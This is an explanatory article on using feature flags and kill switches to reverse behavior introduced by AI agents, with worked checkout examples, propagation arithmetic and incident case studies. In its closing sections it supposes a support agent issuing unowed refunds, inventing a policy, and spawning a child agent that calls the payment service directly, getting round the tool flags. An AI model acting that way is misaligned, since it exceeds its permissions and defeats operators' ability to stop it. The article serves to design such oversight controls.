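# Feature flags and kill switches for reversing changes made by AI agents

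## What is a feature flag, and how does switching one off reverse new behavior?

A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads while it runs to decide which code or behavior is active. People can change what the program does by changing the setting, without building and installing a new version. Software companies have used flags since at least 2009 to release new features gradually and withdraw them quickly if they cause problems. Flags have recently drawn attention as a safeguard for the work of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as editing code or calling a web service. If an agent's change turns out badly, an operator can switch off the flag for that change and return users to the previous behavior.

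OpenFeature's *Glossary*, part of an open standard that several flag services follow, defines a feature flag as a way to offer alternative code paths in deployed software and choose between them at run time using a set of rules. Older texts call the same thing a feature toggle, bit, flipper or switch.

### A new checkout, switched on and off

Suppose that an online shop asks a coding agent to rewrite its checkout. The agent leaves the existing checkout alone, writes the new one next to it, and adds a few lines that choose between the two. In JavaScript, and in a form close to the beginner's guide that Cloudflare publishes for its flag service Flagship, those lines look like this:

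```js
const useNew = await flags.getBooleanValue(
  "new-checkout",        // flag key
  false,                 // fallback value
  { userId: user.id }    // user context
);

if (useNew) {
  return newCheckout(order);        // new path
} else {
  return standardCheckout(order);   // old path
}
```

The flag key is the name under which the flag service stores the flag. The call to `getBooleanValue` evaluates the flag, which means it gets the flag's value for a given user or request. The user context holds facts about the user that the service compares with its rules. Here it holds only an ID, but it could also include a country or a subscription plan. The fallback value, set in the code, is what the program uses when it cannot get the flag's current value, for instance because the connection to the service has failed. The flag service stores a separate default, which is easy to confuse with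 the fallback. According to Cloudflare's *Concepts*, a disabled flag always returns this stored default, regardless of the rules for particular users. The two values can differ, so a careful team sets both deliberately.

The shop now puts the new code on its servers with the flag off, and customers notice nothing. An engineer then sets the rollout percentage (the share of users or requests for which the flag is on) to 5, so one customer in twenty gets the new checkout. Failed payments rise among those customers, and the engineer flips the flag (changes its live value) back to off. Once the changed value has spread to every running copy of the program (propagation), each new evaluation returns `false` and each new order takes the old path. Orders that the new checkout has already written to the database stay as they are.

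GitLab's *Feature Flags*, a page of instructions for engineers handling an incident, gives a one-line command for switching a flag off from the company's chat program: `/chatops run feature set <flag-name> false`. The faulty code stays on the servers, where engineers can study it without keeping customers waiting.

Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes almost the same sequence as a way for agents to bring their own code into production. In that version, the agent also turns the flag on for a small group, watches the results, and turns it off again if something breaks.

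### Deploying, releasing and going back

The example works because the shop deployed the new checkout before releasing it. Deploying code means putting it on production machines, the ones that serve real users, and releasing it means letting it affect those users. Thoughtworks' *Decoupling deployment from release* (2015) recommended that software teams use the two words strictly in these senses. Without a flag or similar device, deploying code also releases it, so reversing a bad release requires another deployment.

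Reversing a change by redeploying code is usually slower than switching off a flag. Redeploying requires a build, a run through the deployment pipeline and often a review, according to Spotify's material for its own flag service. FeatBit's *AI Release Engineering* puts the wait at 5 to 20 minutes even with a fast pipeline. Both companies sell feature flag products, but GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* describes a similar contrast in the company's own practice: disabling a flag takes seconds, while rolling back a deployment may take minutes and holds up other teams' deployments. The gap depends on the platform. Cloudflare acknowledges that programs on its Workers platform deploy in seconds, so changing a value in the source code and redeploying is fast enough for most situations.

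Even on a fast platform, going back to an earlier version of the program undoes more than switching off a flag, because it removes every change made since. If the shop deployed its new checkout together with a fix to the tax calculation, going back to the previous version would also bring back the tax error, whereas switching off the flag would remove the new checkout and keep the fix. An engineer could instead undo only the checkout change in the source code and deploy the result, but someone would have to prepare and test that new build while customers' payments are failing.

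Faults outside the code the flag guards still require a redeploy. For example, if the agent also upgraded a shared library and the upgrade crashes the program at startup, the program never reaches the flag check.

### Origins

Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, trace the first use of feature flags for frequent delivery to the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2009. Flickr's developers all worked on a single shared version of the code and put it on the production servers several times a day, so they needed a way to handle features that took months to finish. Flickr's *Flipping Out*, a December 2009 post by the developer Ross Harmes, describes a setting called `enable_unicorn_polo`, which was false in production and true on the developers' machines. To launch the feature, the team changed one `false` to `true`. Flags were also used early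 on to turn features off. Allspaw and Hammond (2009), in *10 deploys per day*, a talk given that June, listed "free contingency switches" among the things flags provide. Late that year, John Allspaw, who managed operations engineering at Flickr, wrote to his superiors at Yahoo, the site's owner, in a letter reproduced in Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012). He explained that when one feature degraded, the team could often turn it off and keep the rest of the site running, and that they had discussed with the product staff in advance which features to give up first. Humble and Farley (2010), in *Continuous Delivery*, set out the wider approach of automating builds, tests and deployments so that software can go live at any time, and flags became one of its standard tools.

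### Kinds of flag

Only some flags are meant to be switched off in an emergency. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, Hodgson (2017) sorts flags mainly by how long they last and how often the on/off decision changes, and adds that different people manage different kinds.

The flag on the new checkout is a release flag, a temporary flag that exposes a new feature gradually and that the team plans to remove afterwards. Hodgson puts the lifespan of such flags at a week or two, or longer when a product manager is holding back a finished feature for, say, a marketing campaign. Developers typically manage them. An experiment flag splits users into groups so that a company can compare two versions. It has to stay unchanged until there is enough data for a meaningful result, which takes hours or weeks, and product staff tend to run it. Permission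 flags control who can use certain features, such as those for paying customers only, and can last for years. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues record another name for them, "long-term business toggles", which suggests that the business side of a company makes the decisions about them.

Hodgson's remaining group of flags is for operators, the people who keep the system running. Most of these flags are short-lived too, but a few are kept almost indefinitely as kill switches, which let operators disable a behavior quickly in an emergency. One online retailer he advised had kill switches for many non-critical parts of its purchasing pages and turned those parts off just before a high-demand product launched. Datadog's *Kill Switches* recommends that such a flag be on by default and that its owners mark it as permanent, so that the software does not report it as stale (a temporary flag that has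 served its purpose but is still in the code).

Switching off a release flag sends customers back to an older checkout, while switching off a kill switch may disable a feature without replacing it. For example, a shop under heavy load may drop its panel of recommended products and show the page without it. During a rollout, though, a release flag also serves as a kill switch, and the same feature can move from one kind of flag to another. In Hodgson's example, a recommendations panel starts behind a release flag, moves to an experiment flag to test whether it increases revenue, and ends behind a switch for operators. The code that checks the flag can stay the same throughout, while the people in charge of the flag change.

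Switching a flag off is reliable under pressure only if "off" means the same thing for every flag. Hodgson advises that "off" should always select the existing behavior and "on" the new one. Flickr's own examples are inconsistent. Its video flag appears as `enable_feature_video` in the 2009 talk and as `disable_feature_video` in Allspaw's letter, so setting it to zero would turn video off in the first case and leave it running in the second.

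### Which customers are in the 5%

When a flag is on for 5% of users, flag services choose who gets the new behavior with a calculation that always gives the same answer for the same person. If the choice were random at each click, a customer could enter an address in the new checkout and then pay in the old one. Cloudflare calls this method consistent hashing. Datadog's *Traffic Splitting and Randomization* calls it deterministic randomization, which is perhaps the better name, since "consistent hashing" more often refers to a method of spreading data over servers.

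*Implementing a random by ID flag type* gives a simple recipe. Join the flag's name to the user's ID and feed the result to a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Keep the remainder after division by 1,000, and divide that by 1,000 to get a fraction *b* between 0 and 1:

*b* = (hash(flag key + user ID) mod 1000) / 1000

The flag is on for this user if *b* is smaller than the rollout percentage written as a fraction. At 5%, the flag is on for a customer with *b* = 0.031 but off for one with *b* = 0.180. The second customer gets the feature when the shop raises the rollout to 25%, and keeps it at 50% and 100%, because a number below 0.25 is also below every higher threshold. Lowering the percentage removes customers in the reverse order, and at zero the flag is off for everyone. The input includes the flag's name so that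 the same people are not the first to be exposed to every new feature.

Stable groups also make problems easier to detect. If 1% of payments fail in the old checkout and 10% fail in the new one, sending 5% of payments through the new checkout raises the shop's overall failure rate only from 1% to 1.45%, which an engineer could mistake for noise. Calculating the rate separately for each flag value shows the tenfold difference. A drawback of stable groups is that if the shop repairs the new checkout and turns the same flag back on at 5%, the calculation picks the same customers, so the people affected by the original problem are the first to try the repaired version.

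All of this depends on an identifier that does not change. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* says that if one user gets different values from one request to the next, the likely cause is a missing identifier. The identifier can also belong to something other than a person. GitHub usually applies a flag to a whole code repository when the change affects how the site stores data, so that everyone working on that repository produces the same kind of record.

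### Two conditions for going back

Switching off a flag restores the earlier behavior only if the old path still exists and still works.

The old code path is meant to be temporary. Cloudflare recommends rolling a feature out to 5%, then 25%, 50% and 100%, and then deleting the old code and the flag. Flickr also deleted old code and flags, because keeping two versions of every feature would have been, in Harmes's word, a "nightmare". After that clean-up, the team has to redeploy to reverse the new behavior.

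It is harder to know whether the old path still works. It may rely on a database column that someone has removed, or on another service that has changed. At a 5% rollout, the evidence that it works is excellent because 95% of customers are still using the old checkout. At 100%, nobody is using it, so it can break without anyone noticing until an operator switches the flag off and sends every customer back to it at once.

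Tests can make up for some of this if they cover the right case. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten on/off flags already allow 1,024, and most flags do not affect one another. *Feature Flag* (2010), an entry on Fowler's site, says two test runs are usually enough for release flags: one with the flags the team expects to be on in the next release switched on, and one with all flags on. Once the new checkout is due to go live, its flag is on in both runs, so neither tests the old checkout. A team that relies on switching the flag off to reverse a change also needs a test with the flag off. Hodgson adds a run with the flags the team is about to release switched off, and GitHub tests its code once with all flags off and once with all flags on.

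### What counts as behavior introduced by an agent

The new behavior is mostly code that an agent wrote, such as the shop's checkout, or a setting that an agent wrote or activated, such as a time limit, a discount rule or a flag's value. It also includes the behavior of agents that are part of a product. Suppose the shop has an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and the shop moves that agent to a new model or gives it new instructions. A flag can control this change even if no code path changes, because a flag's value can be text as well as true or false. The value names the model or set of instructions to use, and changing it back restores the previous one.

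FeatBit recommends flags for this purpose because redeploying a whole service is a crude response to a fault in one set of instructions. It also notes that such faults tend to show up in customer satisfaction or sales rather than in system alerts, so finding them can take minutes to hours. Switching off a flag takes seconds, but this speeds up only the fix and not the detection. The two conditions apply here too, except that the old path is now a model, often one run by another company, and the shop can return to it only while that company keeps it available.

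## How quickly does a switched-off flag take effect?

A switched-off flag can take effect in less than a second or up to an hour, depending mainly on how running programs receive the change. With most services the wait is under a minute. People usually need much longer than that to notice a fault and find its cause.

### From the flip to the last affected request

When the shop's engineer switches off the new checkout, the flag service writes the new value to its database. It then distributes the value, and each of the shop's servers replaces the copy it holds in memory. Servers usually evaluate flags from this local copy so that customers do not have to wait for a network call. LaunchDarkly's *Key Concepts*, part of a guide from a company that sells a flag service, puts a typical evaluation at under a millisecond.

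A server that has received the new value applies it the next time it checks the flag, but an order that has already passed the check continues through the new checkout. An ordinary web request finishes in a second or two. A job that checks the flag once and then processes orders for an hour can stay on the new path for the whole hour, and an AI agent that looks up its instructions only at the start of a long task can stay on it until the task ends. Developers can shorten the wait by checking the flag again at each step, if a task can safely begin under one behavior and finish under the other. If a program checks the flag only at startup, switching the flag off has no effect until someone restarts the program.

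A page already open in a customer's browser may not pick up the change on its own. Server software from Eppo, another flag company, polls for changes automatically, but developers have to turn on polling for browsers or force a refresh.

### Streaming, polling and edge storage

With streaming, each program keeps an open connection to the flag service, which sends changes through it immediately. LaunchDarkly says that updates typically arrive in under 200 milliseconds. It streams by default and recommends polling only where streaming is unsuitable, for example in mobile apps where a permanent connection would use up customers' data.

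Streaming sometimes covers only part of the route from the main flag service to a company's programs. Unleash's *Configure streaming* describes streaming to Edge, a server between the two. Streaming from Edge to the programs is still in beta, and Unleash does not yet recommend it for production, so a flag change may reach Edge at once but not reach a program until that program next checks for updates. Unleash's earlier *Streaming flags is a paper tiger* argued that streaming has little advantage on unreliable public networks, and that client software could instead load its flags at startup and refresh them at chosen events. Refreshing this way may be good enough for a new page layout, but it suits a kill switch poorly because nobody can predict when the switch will be needed.

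With polling, the program checks for flag changes at regular intervals. The default interval is 30 seconds in Datadog's *Server SDK Configuration Sources* and 10 seconds in Statsig's *Server SDKs*. Kameleoon polls every 60 minutes by default. Teams can change all three settings, and a team using a Kameleoon flag as a kill switch should shorten the interval, because many redeployments take less than an hour.

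Edge storage puts copies of the flag values in data centers near users, where the program also runs. One example is Cloudflare's Flagship, which opened to the public in May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Flagship now in public beta* (2026). A flag change goes first to a Durable Object, a small database that exists in only one place and holds the authoritative version of an app's flags and a log of changes. Cloudflare says Flagship then copies the new settings within seconds to Workers KV, a data store that spans the company's network. The data center that receives a customer's request reads the settings from there and works out the flag's value itself. Cloudflare chose this design because a program on its platform may start, answer one request and shut down, which leaves no time for polling and no lasting connection for streaming.

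Cloudflare says a flip in Flagship can take up to 30 seconds to apply worldwide. Cloudflare's *How KV works* gives a longer delay for KV, the underlying store, where a change may take 60 seconds or more to show up in other locations because data centers keep temporary copies of what they have read. The delay is longest in places that have recently read the old value, which are likely to be the places with the most customers. Flagship may keep its copies for less time than KV does by default, but a team that depends on the 30-second figure would do well to time a few test flips. *Global Config Limits and pricing*, from Vercel, another hosting company, gives a limit of 10 seconds for a similar store.

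### The arithmetic of polling

Suppose the shop's servers poll every 30 seconds. A flip is equally likely to come at any moment between two polls, so a given server waits 15 seconds on average and 30 seconds at worst. If there are many servers and they poll at different times, the share still using the old value *t* seconds after the flip is

share = 1 − *t*/30

After 10 seconds, two-thirds of the servers would still be offering the new checkout, and after 20 seconds one-third would. Datadog's software gives up on a poll after 5 seconds by default, keeps its current flag values and tries again 30 seconds later, so one failed poll raises the worst case to about 65 seconds.

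In the meantime, old and new behavior coexist, even for a single customer. The calculation that keeps a customer in the same group works only if every server has the same rollout percentage. While some servers have 5% and others already have zero, a customer may be moved between the old and new checkout partway through an order, so each version must be able to read data the other has saved. Streaming shortens this period but does not eliminate it. Unleash tells operators to expect brief differences between its Edge servers and suggests investigating only those that last longer than a threshold of 5 to 15 minutes.

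### Where the time goes: Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Propagation is only one part of the time between the start of a fault and the return of normal service:

total time = detection + diagnosis + decision + propagation + recovery

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is a useful example because Google published times for most of these. Ventrata, a Google customer whose checkout had trouble that day, reproduces the full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

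The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within its quota. Google had added new quota checks to it on 29 May. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the program's databases and spread around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region. Google's engineers had a kill switch for the new code, which the company calls a "red button".

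| Phase | Minutes from the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 to 2 | Engineers began to assess the incident |
| Diagnosis | 2 to 10 | They found the cause and chose the red button |
| Decision and preparation | 10 to 25 | They got the red button ready to roll out |
| Propagation | 25 to 40 | The red button reached all regions |
| Recovery | 40 to about 160 | Service returned, last of all in us-central1 (Iowa) |

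The decision seems to have been quick, since engineers were already putting the red button in place at minute 10. Preparing it took another 15 minutes, and rolling it out took 15 more. A switch that takes half an hour is closer in speed to a redeployment than to the flips that flag companies advertise. Still, instant propagation would have removed only 15 of the roughly 160 minutes in Iowa, assuming Google measured that figure from the start of the incident, as it did the others.

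Recovery took the longest there. As the many copies of Service Control restarted, they all went to the same database at once and overloaded it. The usual precaution is for each copy to wait a random time before trying again, and to wait longer after each failure. Service Control did not do this, so engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the load to other databases. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, points out that recovery behavior is very hard to test because a system normally runs in a different mode. The *Incident Review* (2025) from GitLab, a Google customer, records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to GitLab's services, ending more than two hours after the red button had reached every region.

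On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter used by all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for customers. Google Cloud reports that its monitoring alerted engineers 17 minutes later. Detection was fast because the failure was so large. The engineers restored the previous configuration and added capacity, and service was back to normal 1 hour and 41 minutes after the alert. The incident lasted almost two hours even though no code needed reversing.

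### Why there was an off switch but no gradual flag

Google had deployed the new quota checks one region at a time, but this didn't expose the fault early because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. Google could turn the checks off with the red button but had no flag for trying them on a few projects first.

In the report that Ventrata reproduced, Google says it normally uses feature flags to enable a feature gradually by region and project, starting with its own internal projects. Google says that with such a flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging", before it reached customers. Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

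Google does not say why this change had no flag. Congdon (2025) considers three explanations in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*. The change may have been hard to put behind a flag, which Congdon thinks fairly unlikely because the red button could disable it. The team may have treated the red button as its safety plan, and how quickly engineers chose it supports this. Or the team may not have followed Google's usual practice, perhaps believing that the regional deployment gave enough protection. Congdon leans toward a lapse by an individual or a team. Hochstein is wary of such conclusions because a list of missing precautions makes engineers look careless without showing why their choices seemed reasonable at the time.

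Hochstein also asks how Google can know that a flag would have exposed the problem in staging, when the code had already run in production for two weeks without failing. A flag would have limited the damage only if the blank fields had appeared while the new checks were on for a few projects or regions. If the checks had already reached 100%, Service Control would still have crashed everywhere. Google has promised to spread data changes more gradually, which addresses this problem directly, and Congdon considers this the most important of the planned fixes.

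Operators want a kill switch to reach every server as soon as possible, which conflicts with gradual spreading. A sensible compromise is to turn new behavior on slowly and off quickly, although turning a flag off by mistake can also do harm. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) traces a May 2025 outage to a configuration change that accidentally disabled a flag.

### How many requests a fault reaches

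The number of requests that go through faulty code is

affected requests = requests per second × seconds × rollout share

At 1,000 requests a second, a 10-minute fault affects 600,000 requests if the feature is fully rolled out and 30,000 if it is at 5%. If one in ten of those requests fails, that makes 60,000 failures or 3,000. The delay before the flag change reaches every server adds little. With 30-second polling, it averages 15 seconds, which accounts for 15,000 requests at full rollout and 750 at 5%. Finding the cause one minute sooner would spare 60,000 requests at full rollout and 3,000 at 5%.

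A small rollout can also make detection slower, because failures accumulate more slowly. Suppose an alert needs 100 failures and 10% of requests through the new path fail. The alert then needs 1,000 requests, which take one second at full rollout and 20 seconds at 5%. The same number of requests are affected before the alert either way. The small rollout reduces the number affected afterwards, while people diagnose the fault, decide what to do and wait for the flip to spread, because those steps take about as long at any percentage.

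The delay matters more for a small shop. If it handles one order a minute and sends 5% of them through the new checkout, that checkout will get one order every 20 minutes and, at the same failure rate, fail about once every 200 minutes, so an engineer who sees no failures in half an hour has learned very little.

All of this assumes that a fault harms only the requests that trigger it. In Google's outage, the faulty code crashed the whole program. If 5% of requests crash a server that handles all of them, most of the other 95% fail too. A gradual rollout is then safer if it starts with a few servers or a single region rather than a percentage of users.

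### When the flag service cannot be reached

A program that loses contact with the flag service usually keeps using the last values it received. LaunchDarkly's software holds them in memory with no expiry date, Datadog's keeps the last settings it accepted, and Flagship keeps using the last ones it distributed if Cloudflare's dashboard is down. The shop's customers notice nothing at first, but its engineers cannot switch anything off in the normal way. If only the streaming connection has failed, LaunchDarkly advises reconfiguring programs to poll.

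A program that starts while the service is unreachable has no earlier values to use, so it takes the fallback value from the code. The choice of fallback therefore matters most when servers restart or a company adds new ones to handle heavy traffic. LaunchDarkly also uses the fallback when a flag has been deleted or never existed.

For kill switches, Datadog recommends a fallback of `true` (on), so that a connection problem does not turn off a working feature. LaunchDarkly's *Maintaining fallback values* gives the same advice for stable features and for operational flags that are normally on. For example, turning off caching (keeping ready-made answers in memory) everywhere at once would slow the site down badly. For features that a team has not fully tested or released to everyone, such as a new checkout much like the shop's, LaunchDarkly recommends "off".

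The two recommendations follow from the same comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the feature is faulty at the moment the flag service fails. Falling back to "on" is better if

*p* × cost of running it while faulty < (1 − *p*) × cost of losing it while it works

A feature that has run well for two years has a very small *p*, and losing it may be expensive. *p* is much larger for a checkout that an agent finished yesterday, and losing that checkout does almost no harm while the old one still works. The same comparison suggests exceptions to Datadog's rule. If a kill switch controls whether the shop's AI agent may issue refunds without approval, a fault could do far more harm than a few hours of slower refunds, so "off" may be the better fallback even if the feature has been reliable.

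A fallback of "on" can also turn a switched-off feature back on. Suppose operators switch off a faulty recommendations panel and the flag service then goes down. Servers that keep running leave the panel off, but any server that restarts during the outage uses the fallback value and turns the panel back on. LaunchDarkly offers an optional data store that can supply saved flag values to servers when they start, which reduces this risk.

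Fallback values can also become outdated, because they are written in the code and don't change when someone flips the flag. When a new checkout has been rolled out to 5% of customers, a fallback of `false` keeps nearly all of them on the checkout they already use. At 100%, the same fallback sends customers who reach a newly started server back to an old checkout that nobody has used for weeks. LaunchDarkly suggests reviewing the fallback as a rollout progresses, and its sample record for a new checkout sets the next review at 50%. Once a temporary flag is no longer needed, the company advises teams to consider removing it instead of changing its fallback to `true`.

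## What does switching a flag off fail to undo?

Switching a flag off changes which code runs from then on, but it does not restore anything the new code has already altered. Any damage has to be repaired separately. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many servers, calls its flags feature gates. According to the developer guidance in Kubernetes' *Document feature gates more*, disabling a gate should prevent "any further damage" from a feature's bugs.

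When the shop's engineer switches off the new checkout, its effects remain in many places:

| Left behind | After the flip | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved orders | They keep the format in which the new checkout wrote them | Make the old code able to read them, or convert them |
| Queued jobs | Background programs go on charging cards and reserving stock | Pause the queue and inspect the jobs |
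| Cached pages | Customers see the new checkout's output until the copies expire | Clear the cache |
| Emails | Customers still have them | Send a correction |
| Card payments | The charges stand | Issue refunds |
| Requests to other companies | A courier may already be collecting a parcel | Cancel with the courier, if there is still time |

Switching a flag off does not remove jobs already in a queue, so these need planning in advance. Suppose the new checkout queues a job for each order, and a separate program charges the card a few minutes later. If that program ignores the flag, it will keep processing the remaining jobs after the flag is off. If it checks the flag, it will run the old charging code on jobs that the new checkout wrote, which may be worse. A safer design saves the flag's value in each job, so that each order finishes on the code path where it started. It also gives operators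 a separate way to pause the queue.

Repairs can cause damage too. If a script that issues refunds crashes halfway and someone reruns it, it may pay some customers twice unless it records each refund as it goes.

### 5,000 orders that the old checkout cannot read

Suppose the old checkout saves a single total for each order. The new one lets customers split a payment between a gift card and a bank card, so it saves a list instead:

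```
old:  { "id": 71, "total": 50 }
new:  { "id": 72, "payments": [ { "gift_card": 20 }, { "card": 30 } ] }
```

By the time the engineer switches the flag off, the new checkout has saved 5,000 orders in the new format. Customers can still place new orders normally, but when someone asks for a refund on one of those 5,000, the old code looks for `total` and finds nothing. The safest result is an error message. Some programs would instead treat the missing number as zero and refund nothing. Others would save the order again without the `payments` list, deleting the only record of how the customer paid.

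Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* that changes to how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason Amazon cannot roll back. He is discussing redeploying an older version, but switching off a flag has the same problem whenever the old code path reads data that the new one wrote.

Amazon solves this by splitting the change into two deployments. The first, "prepare", enables every server to read both formats while still writing the old one. The second, "activate", starts writing the new format. In the shop, turning on the flag would replace the second deployment. This works only if the code that reads both formats is outside the flag. An agent told to put everything new behind the flag might include that code, and switching the flag off would then leave the shop unable to read the 5,000 orders.

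Deployment tools can report success when only a minimum number of servers have the new version, so Pokkunuri checked every server before moving on. Amazon usually waits a few days between the two steps of this method, because after the second it can no longer return to the version that preceded the first. The code for reading the old format has to stay until someone has converted every old record.

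The shop could instead have the new checkout save both `payments` and `total`, so that the old code would need no changes. freeCodeCamp gives a similar example, in which a program saves a user's name in both an old database column and a new one so that the previous version of the program still works.

The two copies can end up with different values, though. If the old checkout later reduces an order's total from 50 to 40 without updating the list, the new checkout will read the wrong amount when the flag goes back on. Under a rule in Kubernetes' guide to changing stored data, the server updates the new field to match when an older program changes only the old one. The old field may also be unable to hold all the new information. A total of 50 does not show that 20 came from a gift card, so the old code might refund the full 50 to the bank card.

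Ordinary tests can miss all of this. A test with the flag off and an empty database will pass because the database contains no orders in the new format. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database, which warns that a rollback may not return a system to its original state and that tests often omit this step. The DynamoDB team therefore rolls new software back on purpose before running functional tests. The equivalent for the shop is to switch the flag on in a test system, place some orders, switch it off, and then edit and refund those orders.

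Without these precautions, the shop has to repair the data while customers wait. It can deploy a version of the old checkout that reads both formats, but that requires the redeployment the flag was meant to avoid. It can also write a script to convert the 5,000 orders. If the script handles 98% of them and an employee needs six minutes for each of the remaining 100, the manual work takes ten hours. Restoring a database backup would be worse, because at a 5% rollout customers placed about 95,000 other orders in the same period, and the shop would lose those as well. If the shop saved a format version number with its data, as Amazon does, it could at least find the affected orders easily.

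### How Kubernetes handles a stored field

Kubernetes has a general rule for data that users saved while a feature was on, and its AnyVolumeDataSource gate is a good example. Users request disk storage by submitting a claim, a saved record that describes the storage they want. With the gate on, a claim could use a new field, `dataSourceRef`, to name almost any source of data to fill the new storage, such as a disk image or a backup.

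Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, reproduces the code that handles this field when the gate is off:

```go
if !utilfeature.DefaultFeatureGate.Enabled(features.AnyVolumeDataSource) {
    if !dataSourceRefInUse(oldPVCSpec) {
        pvcSpec.DataSourceRef = nil
    }
}
```

The first line checks that the gate is off. The second checks whether the saved version of the claim already uses the field. If it doesn't, the third line empties the field before the server saves the claim. A new claim has no saved version, so it loses the field. A claim that already uses the field keeps it, even when someone edits another part of the claim.

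The Kubernetes guide explains why servers must keep existing values. During an upgrade, a newer server with a feature on and an older server with it off may handle the same records. If the older server cleared the feature's field whenever it updated a record, it would delete data that the newer one had accepted.

Switching the gate off stops the feature even for claims that keep the field's value. Kubernetes' *KEP-1495*, the design document for this gate, warns that operators may have to delete claims that were waiting for data when the gate was switched off, because nothing will ever fill them. If the gate is switched back on, claims that kept the field behave as they did before. The document records that no tests covered switching the gate on and off, although the developers were testing upgrades and rollbacks on a prototype.

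The developers also learned not to change what an existing field means. They first extended an older field, `dataSource`, to accept the new sources, but Kubernetes (2021) reports that this caused compatibility problems, so they added `dataSourceRef` instead. The shop would likewise be better off putting its payment list in a new field and keeping the meaning of `total` unchanged.

Unlike the shop's flag, a Kubernetes gate normally can't be changed without restarting a component. This gate can also no longer be used to turn the feature off, because Kubernetes (2025) made the feature permanent in version 1.33. The rule is still useful to the shop. With the flag off, new orders would not get a `payments` list, but orders that already had one would keep it. The shop would need to go further than Kubernetes, which can leave a claim unfilled, because the shop can't leave a paying customer without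 a refund.

### Changes outside the guarded code

The checkout flag works because the agent left the old checkout alone. An agent given the same task might change a good deal more.

Suppose an agent adds a new checkout behind a flag and also edits `roundPrice`, a function that both the old and new checkouts use. Switching the flag off brings back the old checkout but keeps the new rounding, a combination the shop has never released or tested. The flag service shows the feature as off, so an engineer may look elsewhere for the cause of wrong prices.

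Even a small change to shared code can be hard to put behind a flag. Pokkunuri describes servers that send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers still running the old version will disconnect from it. Putting the interval behind a flag would not prevent this, because servers would have different values while the flag change spread. The safe order is to make every server tolerate a ten-second gap before changing how often they send.

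Switching off the checkout flag would also not reverse an upgrade to a library or to Java itself. A program normally loads one version of a library, which both the old and new paths use. Besides the startup crash described earlier, an upgrade can make saved data unreadable. AWS avoids saving Java's built-in data structures directly, because a Java upgrade may change their internal form and the program may then fail to read what it saved before.

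Refactors reorganize code and aren't meant to change what it does. Putting a refactor behind a flag is impractical when it affects hundreds of files, because the team would have to keep the old and new versions of every affected function. The team can instead revert the refactor in the source code and redeploy, but this gets harder as later work builds on the new structure.

Changes to infrastructure and permissions take effect in systems that don't read the flag. Switching it off won't restore a database column the agent deleted, close a network port it opened or revoke the access it gave the checkout to all customer records. FeatBit's *How to Control AI Agents in Production with Feature Flags* recommends enforcing permissions separately, with credentials that allow only the necessary actions, and using flags to choose among the behaviors those permissions allow.

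A reviewer can find most of these gaps by marking everything in the agent's change that takes effect even when the flag is off. Each marked item needs its own way to be reversed.

### Flags on an agent's prompts, models and tools

In the talk *Agents Need Feature Flags* (AI Engineer, 2026), backend engineer Sachin Gupta proposes that an AI agent built into a product have separate flags for its prompt (its written instructions), its model, its tools, what it remembers between conversations and how much it may do without human approval. He would start with a kill switch for the whole agent and one for each tool.

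If each tool has its own flag, an operator can turn off one tool without stopping the agent. For example, if the shop's support agent starts issuing refunds that customers are not owed, the operator can turn off the refund tool and let the agent keep answering questions. In one of Gupta's examples, an agent that has lost its email tool offers to draft the message for the user to copy.

The check belongs in the code that carries out the tool call, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. In simplified form:

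```js
async function runTool(name, args, context) {
  const allowed = await flags.getBooleanValue(
    "agent-tool-" + name, false, context
  );
  if (!allowed) return { error: "This tool is switched off" };
  return tools[name](args);
}
```

Many programs instead read the flag once, when a conversation begins, and use it to build the model's list of tools. A conversation that started before the flag was switched off keeps the tool until it ends. Suppose 300 conversations start each hour, each lasts 20 minutes, and the agent calls a flagged tool every 2 minutes. About 100 conversations are under way at any moment, with an average of 10 minutes left, so the agent would make about 500 more calls after the operator switched the tool off. If the program checked the flag before every call, the only calls to go through would be those that had already passed the check and those made while the change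 was still spreading.

The extra checks add almost nothing to the seconds that a model's reply usually takes. A better reason to read some flags only once is that an agent that changes its prompt or model halfway through a conversation may contradict what it told the customer earlier. It is reasonable to set the prompt and model once, at the start of a conversation, for ordinary rollouts, but to check tool permissions and the kill switch before every action. Gupta goes further and recommends reading flags again at each turn.

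Restoring the old prompt mid-conversation does not erase the effects of the faulty one either. The model normally receives the earlier messages again at each turn, so if the agent invented a returns policy in its second reply, that policy is still in its input when it writes its tenth. The agent may also have saved the false policy to its long-term memory, where it could affect later conversations. The shop would need to correct or end the affected conversations and remove the policy from memory. Similarly, Gupta warns that a cache in front of the model may keep returning answers generated under the previous prompt after the flag has changed.

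### Conversations and child agents already under way

Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. If the shop's support agent passes its tool calls through `runTool` but starts a child agent that calls the payment service directly, switching off refunds stops the parent from issuing them but not the child. Gupta calls this the biggest failure he sees and recommends sending every child's model and tool calls through the same checks.

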